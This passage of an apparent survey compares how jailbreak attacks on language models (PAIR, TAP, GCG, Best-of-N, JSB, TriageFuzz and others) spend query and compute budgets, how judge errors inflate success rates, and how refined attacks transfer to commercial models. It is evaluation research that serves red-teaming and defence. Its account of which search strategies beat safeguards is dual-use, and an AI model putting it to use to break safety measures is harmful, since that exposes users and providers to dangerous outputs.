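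A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request, with one point for each limit on the number of steps. An attack stops on a request once it succeeds, so easy requests use little computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve by the computation at which success first reaches 50%. They ran each attack for up to 10 steps, with 10 random seeds. One of their targets was Tulu3-8B-DPO, a version of the open model Tulu 3 trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

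| Attack on Tulu3-8B-DPO | HarmBench: ASR after 10 steps | HarmBench: TFLOPs to 50% | JailbreakBench: ASR after 10 steps | JailbreakBench: TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 67% | 40.9 | 73% | 37.1 |
| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 | 74% | 88.6 |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 | 58% | 482.9 |

On HarmBench, PAIR eventually succeeds on more requests, but templates reach a 50% attack success rate (ASR) with about half the computation. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's advantage in final ASR almost disappears, and it needs 2.4 times as much computation as templates to reach 50%. The trade-off also depends on the target. Against the version of Tulu 3 from the next training stage, templates do better on both measures, with an ASR of 90% on HarmBench compared with 79% for PAIR.

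The 50% mark can't be used to rank attacks that never reach it. On an earlier version of Tulu 3, neither PAIR nor GCG reached it within 10 steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also report average efficiency, the success gained per unit of computation over the whole curve. PAIR's average efficiency was seven times as high as GCG's.

The ratios in these results are more reliable than the totals. The token lengths in the paper imply costs three to five times those in its results tables, but about the same ratio between GCG and templates. The comparison also puts GCG at a disadvantage by limiting it to 10 steps, the very beginning of a standard 500-step run. Ehghaghi and colleagues call this limit a query budget, but they count each GCG step as one query even though it tests 128 candidates.

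PAIR's success rate may be too high. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' version, the judge compares the target's reply with the latest rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR starts with a request about illegal downloads and by the tenth step has rewritten it into a question about sharing open-source software. The judge counts the harmless answer as a success. If this happens often, some of PAIR's lead on HarmBench comes from requests that stopped being harmful.

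FLOPs also rise with the size of the target, even when the attack gets no harder. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5, the computation that GCG needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. Much of this increase arises because each pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation. When the target is a hosted chatbot, the provider runs the model, so the attacker pays the provider's price and may never learn how much computation was used.

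### Counting calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using calls to the target model as the shared budget. Every attack must make these calls, anyone can count them, and each one exposes the attacker to rate limits and account bans. The paper counts calls to the attacker model separately because the two kinds of calls aren't interchangeable.

Each independently generated reply counts as one call, even if the attacker requests several in a batch. Blocked replies and refusals also count, as do replies that a method collects while warming up or building its stock of strategies. Each fixed template is tried once, with the target at temperature 0, because repeating it would add nothing.

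He and colleagues ran 11 attacks under these rules. The table gives average success rates for four of them on JailbreakBench, across five targets: two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. The ReNeLLM attack uses a language model to rewrite the request and then places it inside a scenario.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
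| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP beats Best-of-N at 5 calls, ties with it at 30 and loses at 100. The order also reverses on HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B alone, where TAP scores 60.5% and Best-of-N 43.5% at 5 calls, but TAP scores 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0% at 100.

Giving attacks the same budget doesn't guarantee that each is configured to make good use of it. In the comparison by He et al., PAIR rises from last of eight attacks at 1 call to third at 5, then falls to sixth at 100. Its configuration may explain some of the fall, because He et al. ran it as a single chain of up to 100 steps, whereas its designers recommend many short streams.

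ReNeLLM needs few target calls because it does most of its computation before querying the target. To reach 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B, it needed a budget of 1 target call and averaged 17.5 attacker calls per request, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed a budget of 4 target calls and averaged 30.3 attacker calls. Rainbow Teaming, which builds an archive of varied prompts, needed a budget of 82 target calls and averaged 20.0 attacker calls. An attacker worried about detection would therefore prefer ReNeLLM, but one paying for an expensive attacker model might not. These figures understate ReNeLLM's total computation because it also runs a separate classifier on each rewrite, and He and colleagues don't count those calls.

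Average query counts and success rates can be combined into a cost per success. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, defines it as

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average amount spent per request, including failures. In He and colleagues' HarmBench results for Llama-3.1-8B at a budget of 100, Best-of-N averaged 27.4 calls and TAP averaged 16.2. Dividing by their success rates gives 28.5 calls per success for Best-of-N and 17.7 for TAP. Best-of-N succeeds on more requests, but TAP is cheaper for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer. For someone who wants an answer to one particular request, the average is less useful, because that request may be one of the hard ones.

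Calls also differ in length, so *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks as runnable code, reports tokens alongside ASR. PAIR is among its most successful attacks but also among those that use the most tokens, while ReNeLLM gets competitive results with far fewer. *Jailbreak Foundry* gives each attack the budget from its original paper because a common limit could change how a method is meant to operate. GCG's 10-step runs show that this can happen. But results at unequal budgets can't establish which attack is more efficient, so an evaluator needs to compare the attacks at several shared budgets and adjust each attack to suit each budget.

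When an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, money is a better measure than the average number of queries per request, because the attacker pays for the search only once. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompts that work on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subject areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks. In July 2026, they used a random search through combinations of known techniques and estimated that finding one would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

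### A discount for extra queries

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* builds the number of queries into the success rate itself. For each request $i$, let $S_i$ be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $K_i$ be the number of queries after the first, and let $N$ be the maximum number of extra queries. The score for the request is

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\ S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

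and the metric, ASR_STEP, is the average of $Z_i$ over all requests. The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty. With the paper's choice of $c = 0.2$, a success on the first query scores 1, a success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and a success on the last query scores 0.8. The reason for the discount is that every extra query gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

The experiments used 100 JailbreakBench requests and three small open models. GCG had 250 steps and PAIR had 20. The third attack, PAP, rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique, so it uses no extra queries and its score doesn't change.

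| Target | GCG: ASR → ASR_STEP | PAIR: ASR → ASR_STEP | PAP: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

PAIR's score is exactly 0.8 times its ASR on all three models, a loss of between 3.4 and 12 percentage points. Counting every success as taking the full 20 steps would give this result, in which case the loss varies only because ASR varies and doesn't show how quickly PAIR succeeded. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* instead takes the wide range of losses as a sign that steps mean different things in different attacks.

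The paper is inconsistent about when PAIR stops. In the definition of the metric, an attack ends at its first success, but in the discussion of the results, PAIR uses all 20 iterations. If PAIR had stopped at its first success, and successes had been spread evenly over the run, the average discount would have been about 7% instead of 20%, and PAIR's score on Zephyr would have been about 56% instead of the reported 48%.

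GCG also ran to the end, but the metric counted its steps only up to the one with the best suffix. As a result, GCG lost 15 to 16% of its ASR over 250 steps, and PAIR lost 20% over 20 steps. The formula divides each attack's steps by that attack's own limit, so it doesn't account for one limit being much larger than the other.

The penalty also changes the ranking. By ASR, PAIR beats PAP on Vicuna and Mistral, but by ASR_STEP it loses on both. With $c = 0.1$, PAIR would still lose on Vicuna but would win on Mistral. Choosing the right value of $c$ requires an estimate of how likely each extra query is to get the attacker caught, which the data don't provide. Without that estimate, it's more informative to report ASR and the average query count separately.

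### The best of many replies against a single reply

Success rates for two attacks can measure different things even when the attacks share a test set and judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) examines a 2023 paper that compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged but alters how the target samples its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the 2023 paper reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

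The method tried 49 sampling settings and collected 8 replies with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the judge assessed that one. GCG optimised a suffix over 500 steps but then got only one reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%. The reported gap therefore doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would succeed if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked.

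They also drew 49 replies at each sampling setting to test whether the settings mattered. On the same model, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one reply, but fewer had almost no chance of success. This shift barely changes the average success rate for one reply, but it greatly increases the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49.

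Repeated sampling can be effective enough that a new jailbreak should have to beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The requests came from a study of 17 jailbreak methods that allowed about 50 attempts. In that study, the best method reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

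The comparison is suggestive but not exact, because the two experiments used different judges. Many of the requests also weren't very harmful. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues think only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven are borderline and two are clearly acceptable. A model may answer such questions because there is no reason to refuse. Ordinary chatbot users also usually can't set the temperature to 2.0. Despite these limits, the 83% shows that a high success rate within 50 attempts is weak evidence for a clever attack unless the same test includes 50 attempts without it. It doesn't show that plain repetition defeats well-guarded systems.

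### How judge errors distort success rates

When each request gets one reply, the effect of an imperfect judge is easy to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR be the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

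In their example, an attack has a true success rate of 50% on two different systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies as successes on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. A fair comparison requires the judge to have the same rates of both kinds of error on each system, as well as the same accuracy.

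Judges can disagree about which model is more vulnerable to the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which a rule-based judge gave the attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

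This correction works only for one reply per request. With more replies, false alarms accumulate just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on $1-0.99^{60}$, or about 45%, of requests within 60 queries. The table shows how quickly these false successes accumulate at other error rates.

| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 1 query | 10 queries | 60 queries |
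|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 75% |
| 7% | 7% | 52% | 99% |

The 7% is Llama Guard's rate in Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, where Llama Guard was the most cautious of the three shown earlier. The 2.3% comes from Timm and colleagues, who checked their automated evaluation against 600 human labels.

False alarms also favour attacks with larger budgets. Two attacks might each truly succeed on 30% of requests, one within 5 queries and the other within 60. If the judge catches every real success but wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, the first attack has a measured ASR of 33% and the second 62%.

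In practice the errors aren't independent. A judge rarely labels a plain refusal as a harmful answer, and it may repeat the same error on one request while making none on another. If the errors cluster on a few requests, fewer requests get a false success than the table suggests. The 2.3% may also be too high for ordinary attack traffic, because Timm and colleagues deliberately included many replies that their evaluators had flagged. Both effects would make the error smaller without changing its direction. An evaluator can measure its size by running an attack's full budget on requests that the target reliably refuses and checking the flagged replies by hand.

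Missed successes matter less when an attack succeeds more than once on the same request. Timm and colleagues' evaluators missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, but if the misses are independent, the chance of missing two successes on a request is under 6%. For long searches, it therefore makes sense to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Missed jailbreaks matter more in tests that use a fixed threshold. The evaluators missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate can't be the same for all jailbreaks, since ten passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

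*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. Of 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, human labelers rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also says that the number of replies falls from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end, which supports the 22% figure.) Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, did little better than chance.

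The title overstates the problem somewhat. One judge had already flagged all of these replies, rightly or wrongly, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. This is probably the main reason Timm and colleagues found 89% agreement with human labels. But the flagged replies determine an attack's success rate, so poor accuracy on them is still a serious problem.

False alarms inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR) of Best-of-N most, because it can generate up to 10,000 replies per request and one false alarm is enough to count as a success. In the main example in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N has the highest measured ASR of five attacks, but the lowest after each attack's ASR is multiplied by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. This correction is rough, since it treats a request with twenty flagged replies like a request with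 one.

A better remedy is to continue after the first flagged reply and collect several. If 22% of flagged replies are real successes and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies give a 92% chance that at least one is real, compared with 22% for a single reply. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because sometimes they all make the same mistake.

The choice of judge may have affected the success rates that He and colleagues report. TAP succeeded on 56% of JailbreakBench requests against gpt-oss-20b within 100 calls when Llama Guard 4 was the judge, and on 60% within 20 calls when GPT-4o was. A larger budget can't lower the success rate of the same run, so the difference must come from the judge or from variation between runs.

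### Conditions for a fair comparison

At a fixed budget of $B$ queries per request, a comparison between attacks is fair if it meets these conditions:

- **The budget covers the same things for every attack.** Each reply from the target counts, including blocked ones and any that a method uses for exploration. For a white-box attack such as GCG, this includes every candidate that the target evaluates.
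- **Success has the same definition.** If one attack gets credit for any success among $B$ replies, so must the others. If one submits only its final prompt, the others should have to choose a final prompt as well.
- **Each method suits the budget.** The evaluator should choose settings such as the number of parallel streams on separate requests, with the same amount of tuning for each method. The attacker model should also be the same, because it can matter a great deal. When He and colleagues replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another, the average HarmBench success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a population of prompts, rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.
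- **The target is identical.** This means the same requests, system prompt, guardrail, temperature and maximum reply length.
- **The judge compares replies with the original request.** Its error rates should come from human checks for each attack and target, since a single overall accuracy figure can hide differences between them.
- **The test includes simple baselines.** Unmodified requests and random text changes should each get $B$ queries too.
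- **Other costs appear separately.** Attacker calls, tokens and computation matter to different attackers, and no single weighting suits all of them.

The results should show the success rate at every query budget from 1 to $B$, with error bars. On 100 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence that one attack is better. He et al. estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the requests, which shows how much the results depend on the test set but not how much they would change if someone ran the attacks again.

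## Improving one prompt step by step

An iterative refinement attack uses its queries in a loop. It proposes a prompt, tests it on the target, scores the result, and updates whatever it uses to write the next prompt. Nasr and colleagues treat gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and people working by hand as versions of this loop.

PAIR, one of the simplest versions of this approach, adds each prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score to the attacker model's conversation history. The target sees only the newest prompt, so only the attacker's history carries information from one attempt to the next. The attacker model must also write an assessment of whether each prompt improved on earlier ones. When Chao and colleagues removed this assessment, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B fell from 93% to 87%. Removing the examples from the attacker model's instructions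 lowered it to 76%, so the examples may have mattered more than the assessments.

An attacker can use scores to choose which prompt to keep, but not to work out how to change it. Finding a useful change requires a gradient, a written reply the attacker can interpret, or many more tries.

### How different searches spend their queries

Gradient search tests hundreds of small changes at every step and keeps the best one. Attacker-model refinement makes one large change per step, so it depends on the attacker model producing good rewrites. Branching search tests several rewrites at each step, so one bad rewrite matters less. Mutation search keeps a pool of prompts, alters some of them, and uses the scores mainly to decide which to alter next.

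The same budget therefore allows very different numbers of steps. The table shows how four attacks used 100 target calls, and how often each succeeded, in the HarmBench tests by He and colleagues. GPTFuzzer is a mutation attack that starts from human-written jailbreaks.

| Attack | Use of 100 calls | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | One chain of up to 100 rewrites | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
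| TAP | Up to 10 rounds, keeping up to 10 prompts | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Up to 50 rounds of 2 mutations | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Best-of-N | Random variations, no refinement | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |

TAP beats PAIR on two of the three targets with a tenth of the rounds. Neither beats random variation everywhere.

### From 256,000 evaluations to twenty queries

In 2023, a standard GCG run tested about 256,000 candidates per request. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries," by Chao and colleagues, introduced PAIR. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with an average of 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56%.

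The two query counts aren't directly comparable. PAIR's average excludes failed requests, each of which used all 90 allowed queries. Including them raises the average to about 20 queries per request on Vicuna and 58 on GPT-4, where PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests. GCG's count covers a full run, even if an earlier suffix would have worked. Most of GCG's evaluations also only compute a probability, without generating a reply, which helps explain why it took about 190 times as long as PAIR rather than thousands of times as long. On Llama 2 7B, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests and GCG on 2%.

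Still, the reduction in queries was large. A language model can reframe a whole request in one step, while GCG builds a suffix of about 20 tokens through small replacements.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient search unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommended attacks that work directly on text, though their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. Targets have also become harder for PAIR. *Diagnose Before You Refine* reports that, with 10 queries, PAIR succeeded on 39% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini, 22% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Attacks on strong deployed guardrails again use as many queries as GCG or more, such as the 660,000 that the UK AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's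 classifiers.

### Where the loop fails

**Uninformative refusals.** An attack can't learn from its failed prompts if they all get the same refusal. He et al. suggest that this hurt AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses the target's reply to choose its next strategy. Its success rate was 92.0% on Llama-3.1-8B but 16.0% on gpt-oss-120b. PAIR and TAP also did much worse on gpt-oss-120b, while the success rate of Best-of-N, which ignores what the replies say, fell far less. But Best-of-N's random character changes may simply suit gpt-oss-120b, since they did much worse than TAP on GPT-4o. Running TAP with the target's replies blanked out would help tell these explanations apart. If uniform refusals are the cause, blanking the replies should change TAP's success rate only a little on gpt-oss-120b but a lot on GPT-4o.

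**Local optima.** A search can reach a prompt that beats all its close variations but still doesn't work. PAIR's attacker model, for instance, gets stuck repeating itself in very long chains. A common remedy is to keep spending some queries on prompts that look worse. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, do this with an attack that evolves simulated conversations. Each is an invented exchange that ends in the harmful request, and the attack sends it to the target as a single query. A judge scores the reply from 0 to 5, and the attack groups past conversations by score. It then draws examples for the next one from group $i$ with probability

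$$p_i = 0.9\,\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} + \frac{0.1}{K}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's normalised score, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\tau$ is a temperature that starts at 0.1 and falls during the run. Suppose there are three groups with scores of 4, 3 and 0, which become 0.8, 0.6 and 0. At the start, the attack picks them 83%, 14% and 3% of the time. When $\tau$ has halved, the shares are 92%, 5% and 3%. The search concentrates on its best group, but the second term keeps every group in play.

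Each rewrite can make the request a little milder, until the target answers a harmless question, as happened to PAIR in the example about illegal downloads. This drift can be hard to distinguish from effective disguise. On gpt-oss-120b, none of the original requests in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' test set produced a reply with a harm score of 4 or more, but the final messages of the evolved conversations, sent alone, did so for 48% of the requests. The rewording may have hidden the intent, weakened it, or both.

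Refinement moves towards whatever scores well, including replies that the scorer rates too highly. Each extra step gives a faulty scorer another chance to be wrong, and the search can also home in on its mistakes. Using an independent judge for the final result limits the effect of these mistakes. *Diagnose Before You Refine* does this, but Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b both to guide the search and to count successes, and it is also one of their target models.

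### What richer feedback buys at small budgets

The method in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), is an attempt to get more out of each reply. It uses JEV, the probability-returning model that Li and colleagues tested as a guardrail, to score replies during the search. JEV estimates the probability $P$ that a reply engages with the harmful request and rates how specific the reply is, $S$, from 0 to 1. The score is

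$$m = P \cdot S$$

A flat refusal scores close to 0. A compliant but vague reply, with $P = 0.9$ and $S = 0.3$, scores 0.27. A yes-or-no judge might reject both, which would hide the difference between them.

JEV also rates the reply's relevance and completeness, and the attacker model receives these ratings. If the score has improved and the reply engages with the request, JSB tries to raise the reply's specificity or completeness, whichever is lower. Otherwise it switches strategy. JSB runs six such searches in parallel. A search that has gone through every strategy without progress restarts from the best point any of the six has reached.

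The main tests used 100 AdvBench requests, one random seed, and the same attacker model for every method. With 10 queries, JSB's average success rate on five open models was 84.4%, compared with 72.6% for TAP, 59.6% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 58.8% for PAIR. With 5 queries, JSB beat the next-best method by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of those models.

The feedback probably explains less of this lead than the paper implies. If the six searches take turns, the first five queries are all opening prompts, which the attacker model wrote before it had any feedback. With 10 queries, four searches get one revision each and two get none. JEV can still help by picking the best prompt from those tried, but the lead at 5 queries may come more from the strategies JSB starts with. Testing JSB with a simpler scorer would help settle the question, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

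Tests with a weaker attacker model give better evidence that the feedback helps. When Vicuna-13B replaced Mixtral-8x7B, JSB's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. An attacker model that receives a diagnosis doesn't have to infer why a prompt failed, but ready-made strategies could also explain JSB's smaller drop.

The paper measured success at 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries, and gives the results at 20 only in a chart. On the open models, going from 10 to 40 queries added just 2.4 points. Part of the reason is that JSB had often stopped by then. It ends a search once the score reaches 0.7, but a separate HarmBench classifier decides whether the attack succeeded. The paper also worked out from recorded searches what other stopping scores would have done:

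| JSB stops at a score of | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 83.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.9 | 87.8% |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 90.6% |
| 0.9 | 22.3 | No further gain |

The 2.8-point gain from 0.7 to 0.8 comes from searches that had stopped on a reply JEV accepted but the classifier rejected. A larger budget can't help those searches because they have already ended. From 0.8 to 0.9, JSB used about nine more queries per request with no further gain.

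Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. JSB's success rate was 14% with 5 queries, 19% with 10 and 31% with 40, compared with 25% for TAP at 40. That lead is six requests out of 100, small enough to be chance. Extra queries helped, but less and less. JSB's success rate on requests that had not yet succeeded fell from 14% in the first five queries to about 6% in the next five, and then to under 3% per five queries.

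JSB's prompts were also much less effective against a guardrail that hadn't been used in the search. On Qwen2.5-7B, JSB's success rate with 10 queries fell from 86% to 47% when Llama Guard screened the prompts and to 28% when it screened the replies. An attack can do much better when its search includes the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack each detector's decision and confidence score, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Those detectors look for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes), so the percentages aren't comparable with JSB's. But JSB would probably succeed more than 28% of the time if it refined its prompts against Llama Guard directly.

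### Guidance from a second model

An attack can also get its guidance without using the query budget, by consulting a surrogate, an open model that the attacker runs locally and can inspect. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents TriageFuzz, a mutation attack that works this way. It uses the surrogate's internal signals to estimate which words in a prompt contribute most to a refusal, and an attacker model rewrites mainly those. If every variant fails, the surrogate estimates how likely each is to trigger a refusal, and the attack bases more of the next round on the less likely ones. The target's reply only determines whether the search stops, so uniform refusals shouldn't slow it down.

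On HarmBench requests, TriageFuzz reached 90% success against Gemma-7B, a small open model, with 18 queries, while the next best method needed 62. The gap was wider on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With 25 queries, TriageFuzz succeeded on 80.5% of requests, compared with 28.0% for PAIR and 24.5% for TAP.

TriageFuzz can work only if models tend to refuse the same things. Chen and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.9 between different models' internal refusal scores, but these overstate the support for this assumption because the test mixed harmful prompts with benign ones. If the two groups were the same size, models that agreed only on which prompts were harmful, and ranked them at random within each group, would already have a correlation of 0.75. The search needs models to agree on which of several harmful prompts is closest to working. Changing the surrogate typically moved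 the success rate by only 2 to 4 points, which supports the assumption more directly.

To summarise a whole success curve in one number, Chen and colleagues use the area under it:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{100}\int_0^{100}\text{ASR}(b)\,db$$

This is the average success rate over all budgets from 0 to 100 queries. It is also the average query count in another form. A request that succeeds on query $t$ adds $100-t$ to the area, and a failure adds nothing. If $\bar{c}$ is the average query count, with failures counted as 100, then

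$$\text{AUC} = 1-\frac{\bar{c}}{100}$$

A lead of 0.20 therefore means 20 fewer queries per request. Chen and colleagues report a lead of more than 0.20 over the best baseline across their six open targets. This is probably an average, because TAP had reached 81.5% on Qwen2.5-3B by 25 queries, so TriageFuzz could lead there by at most 18.5 points over the remaining three quarters of the range.

The area gives equal weight to every budget, so it isn't very useful to someone who cares about only one budget. In He and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's average of 16.2 calls gives an area of 0.84, and Best-of-N's average of 27.4 calls gives 0.73, although Best-of-N succeeds on more requests by the end.

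### When further steps still help

Success curves usually flatten as they rise, because fewer requests are left to succeed. The share of remaining requests that succeed in each block of queries is a better measure of whether later steps are worthwhile. The table gives this share for Llama-3-8B, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results.

| Queries | TriageFuzz | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 (average per five) | 24% | 15% | 8% |
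| 11–15 | 35% | 13% | 9% |
| 16–20 | 47% | 9% | 5% |
| 21–25 | 40% | 10% | 5% |

TriageFuzz's share nearly doubles. If attempts were independent and each request had a fixed chance of success, the share could not rise, because the easy requests would drop out first. Later prompts must therefore be more likely to succeed than early ones, which is good evidence that the refinement works.

Some of the rise could come from prompts drifting away from the original request. TriageFuzz edits the words that contribute most to a refusal, and these are often the words that make the request harmful. MD-Judge, the classifier that judges the replies, checks for violations of a safety policy, and a reply can violate the policy without answering the original request.

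TAP's and PAIR's falling shares are harder to interpret because the remaining requests may be more difficult. TriageFuzz's share also falls on Qwen2.5-3B, from an average of 59% per five queries in the first ten to less than 20% after the fifteenth, when only about a tenth of the requests were left.

The definition of success also affects whether further steps look wasted. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave their attack up to 100 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench requests. A harm score of 4 means the reply gives nearly complete instructions, and 5 means even a novice could follow them.

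| Target | Score of 4 or 5 after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5 after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |

They report minimal gains from 10 to 20 attempts on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Success rates were already close to their maximum under the lower standard, but under the higher one, Llama-3.1-70B's rate nearly doubled between 10 and 50 attempts.

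They also conclude that attempts after the 50th bring limited benefit, which doesn't fit their results for gpt-oss-120b. Of the 13 requests that had not reached a score of 4 by then, 8 did so in the next 50 attempts. The last 50 attempts also produced 13 new scores of 5, compared with 9 in the 40 attempts before them. These counts are rough because they come from 50 requests, but they give no reason to stop at 50 attempts on the hardest target.

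An attacker who needs many steps can take most of them on a model other than the target. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 attacks that had earned the top score on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to commercial models. The share that earned a harm score of at least 4 was 70% on GPT-5, 70% on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each commercial model received one query per attack, however long the original search had taken.

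## Dividing a budget between optimisation and sampling

At any temperature above 0, a language model picks each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. An attacker can therefore spend its budget on changing the prompt or on drawing more replies to a prompt it already has. Most published attacks spend nearly all of their budget on changing the prompt. They draw one reply to each prompt they test, or a single reply at the end.

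Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as an allocation problem. An attack takes $T$ steps and draws $n_t$ replies to the prompt it has at step $t$. The attacker chooses these numbers to solve

$$\max_{T,\;n_1,\dots,n_T}\ \text{success}(T,n_1,\dots,n_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\text{opt}}+\sum_{k=1}^{n_t}C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}\right)\le B$$

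Here $C_t^{\text{opt}}$ is the compute used to change the prompt at step $t$, and $C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}$ is the compute used to generate the $k$-th reply at that step. Only the most harmful reply counts, whichever step it came from. The budget $B$ limits FLOPs, not queries. A standard GCG run takes $T = 500$ steps and draws one reply after the last step. Best-of-N draws one reply at every step but doesn't use earlier replies to choose later prompts.

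Beyer and colleagues compared three fixed schedules because there are far too many combinations to test. The first draws every reply from the final prompt after optimisation, the second spreads the replies evenly over all optimisation steps, and the third spreads them over a block of steps at the end.

### What extra replies add

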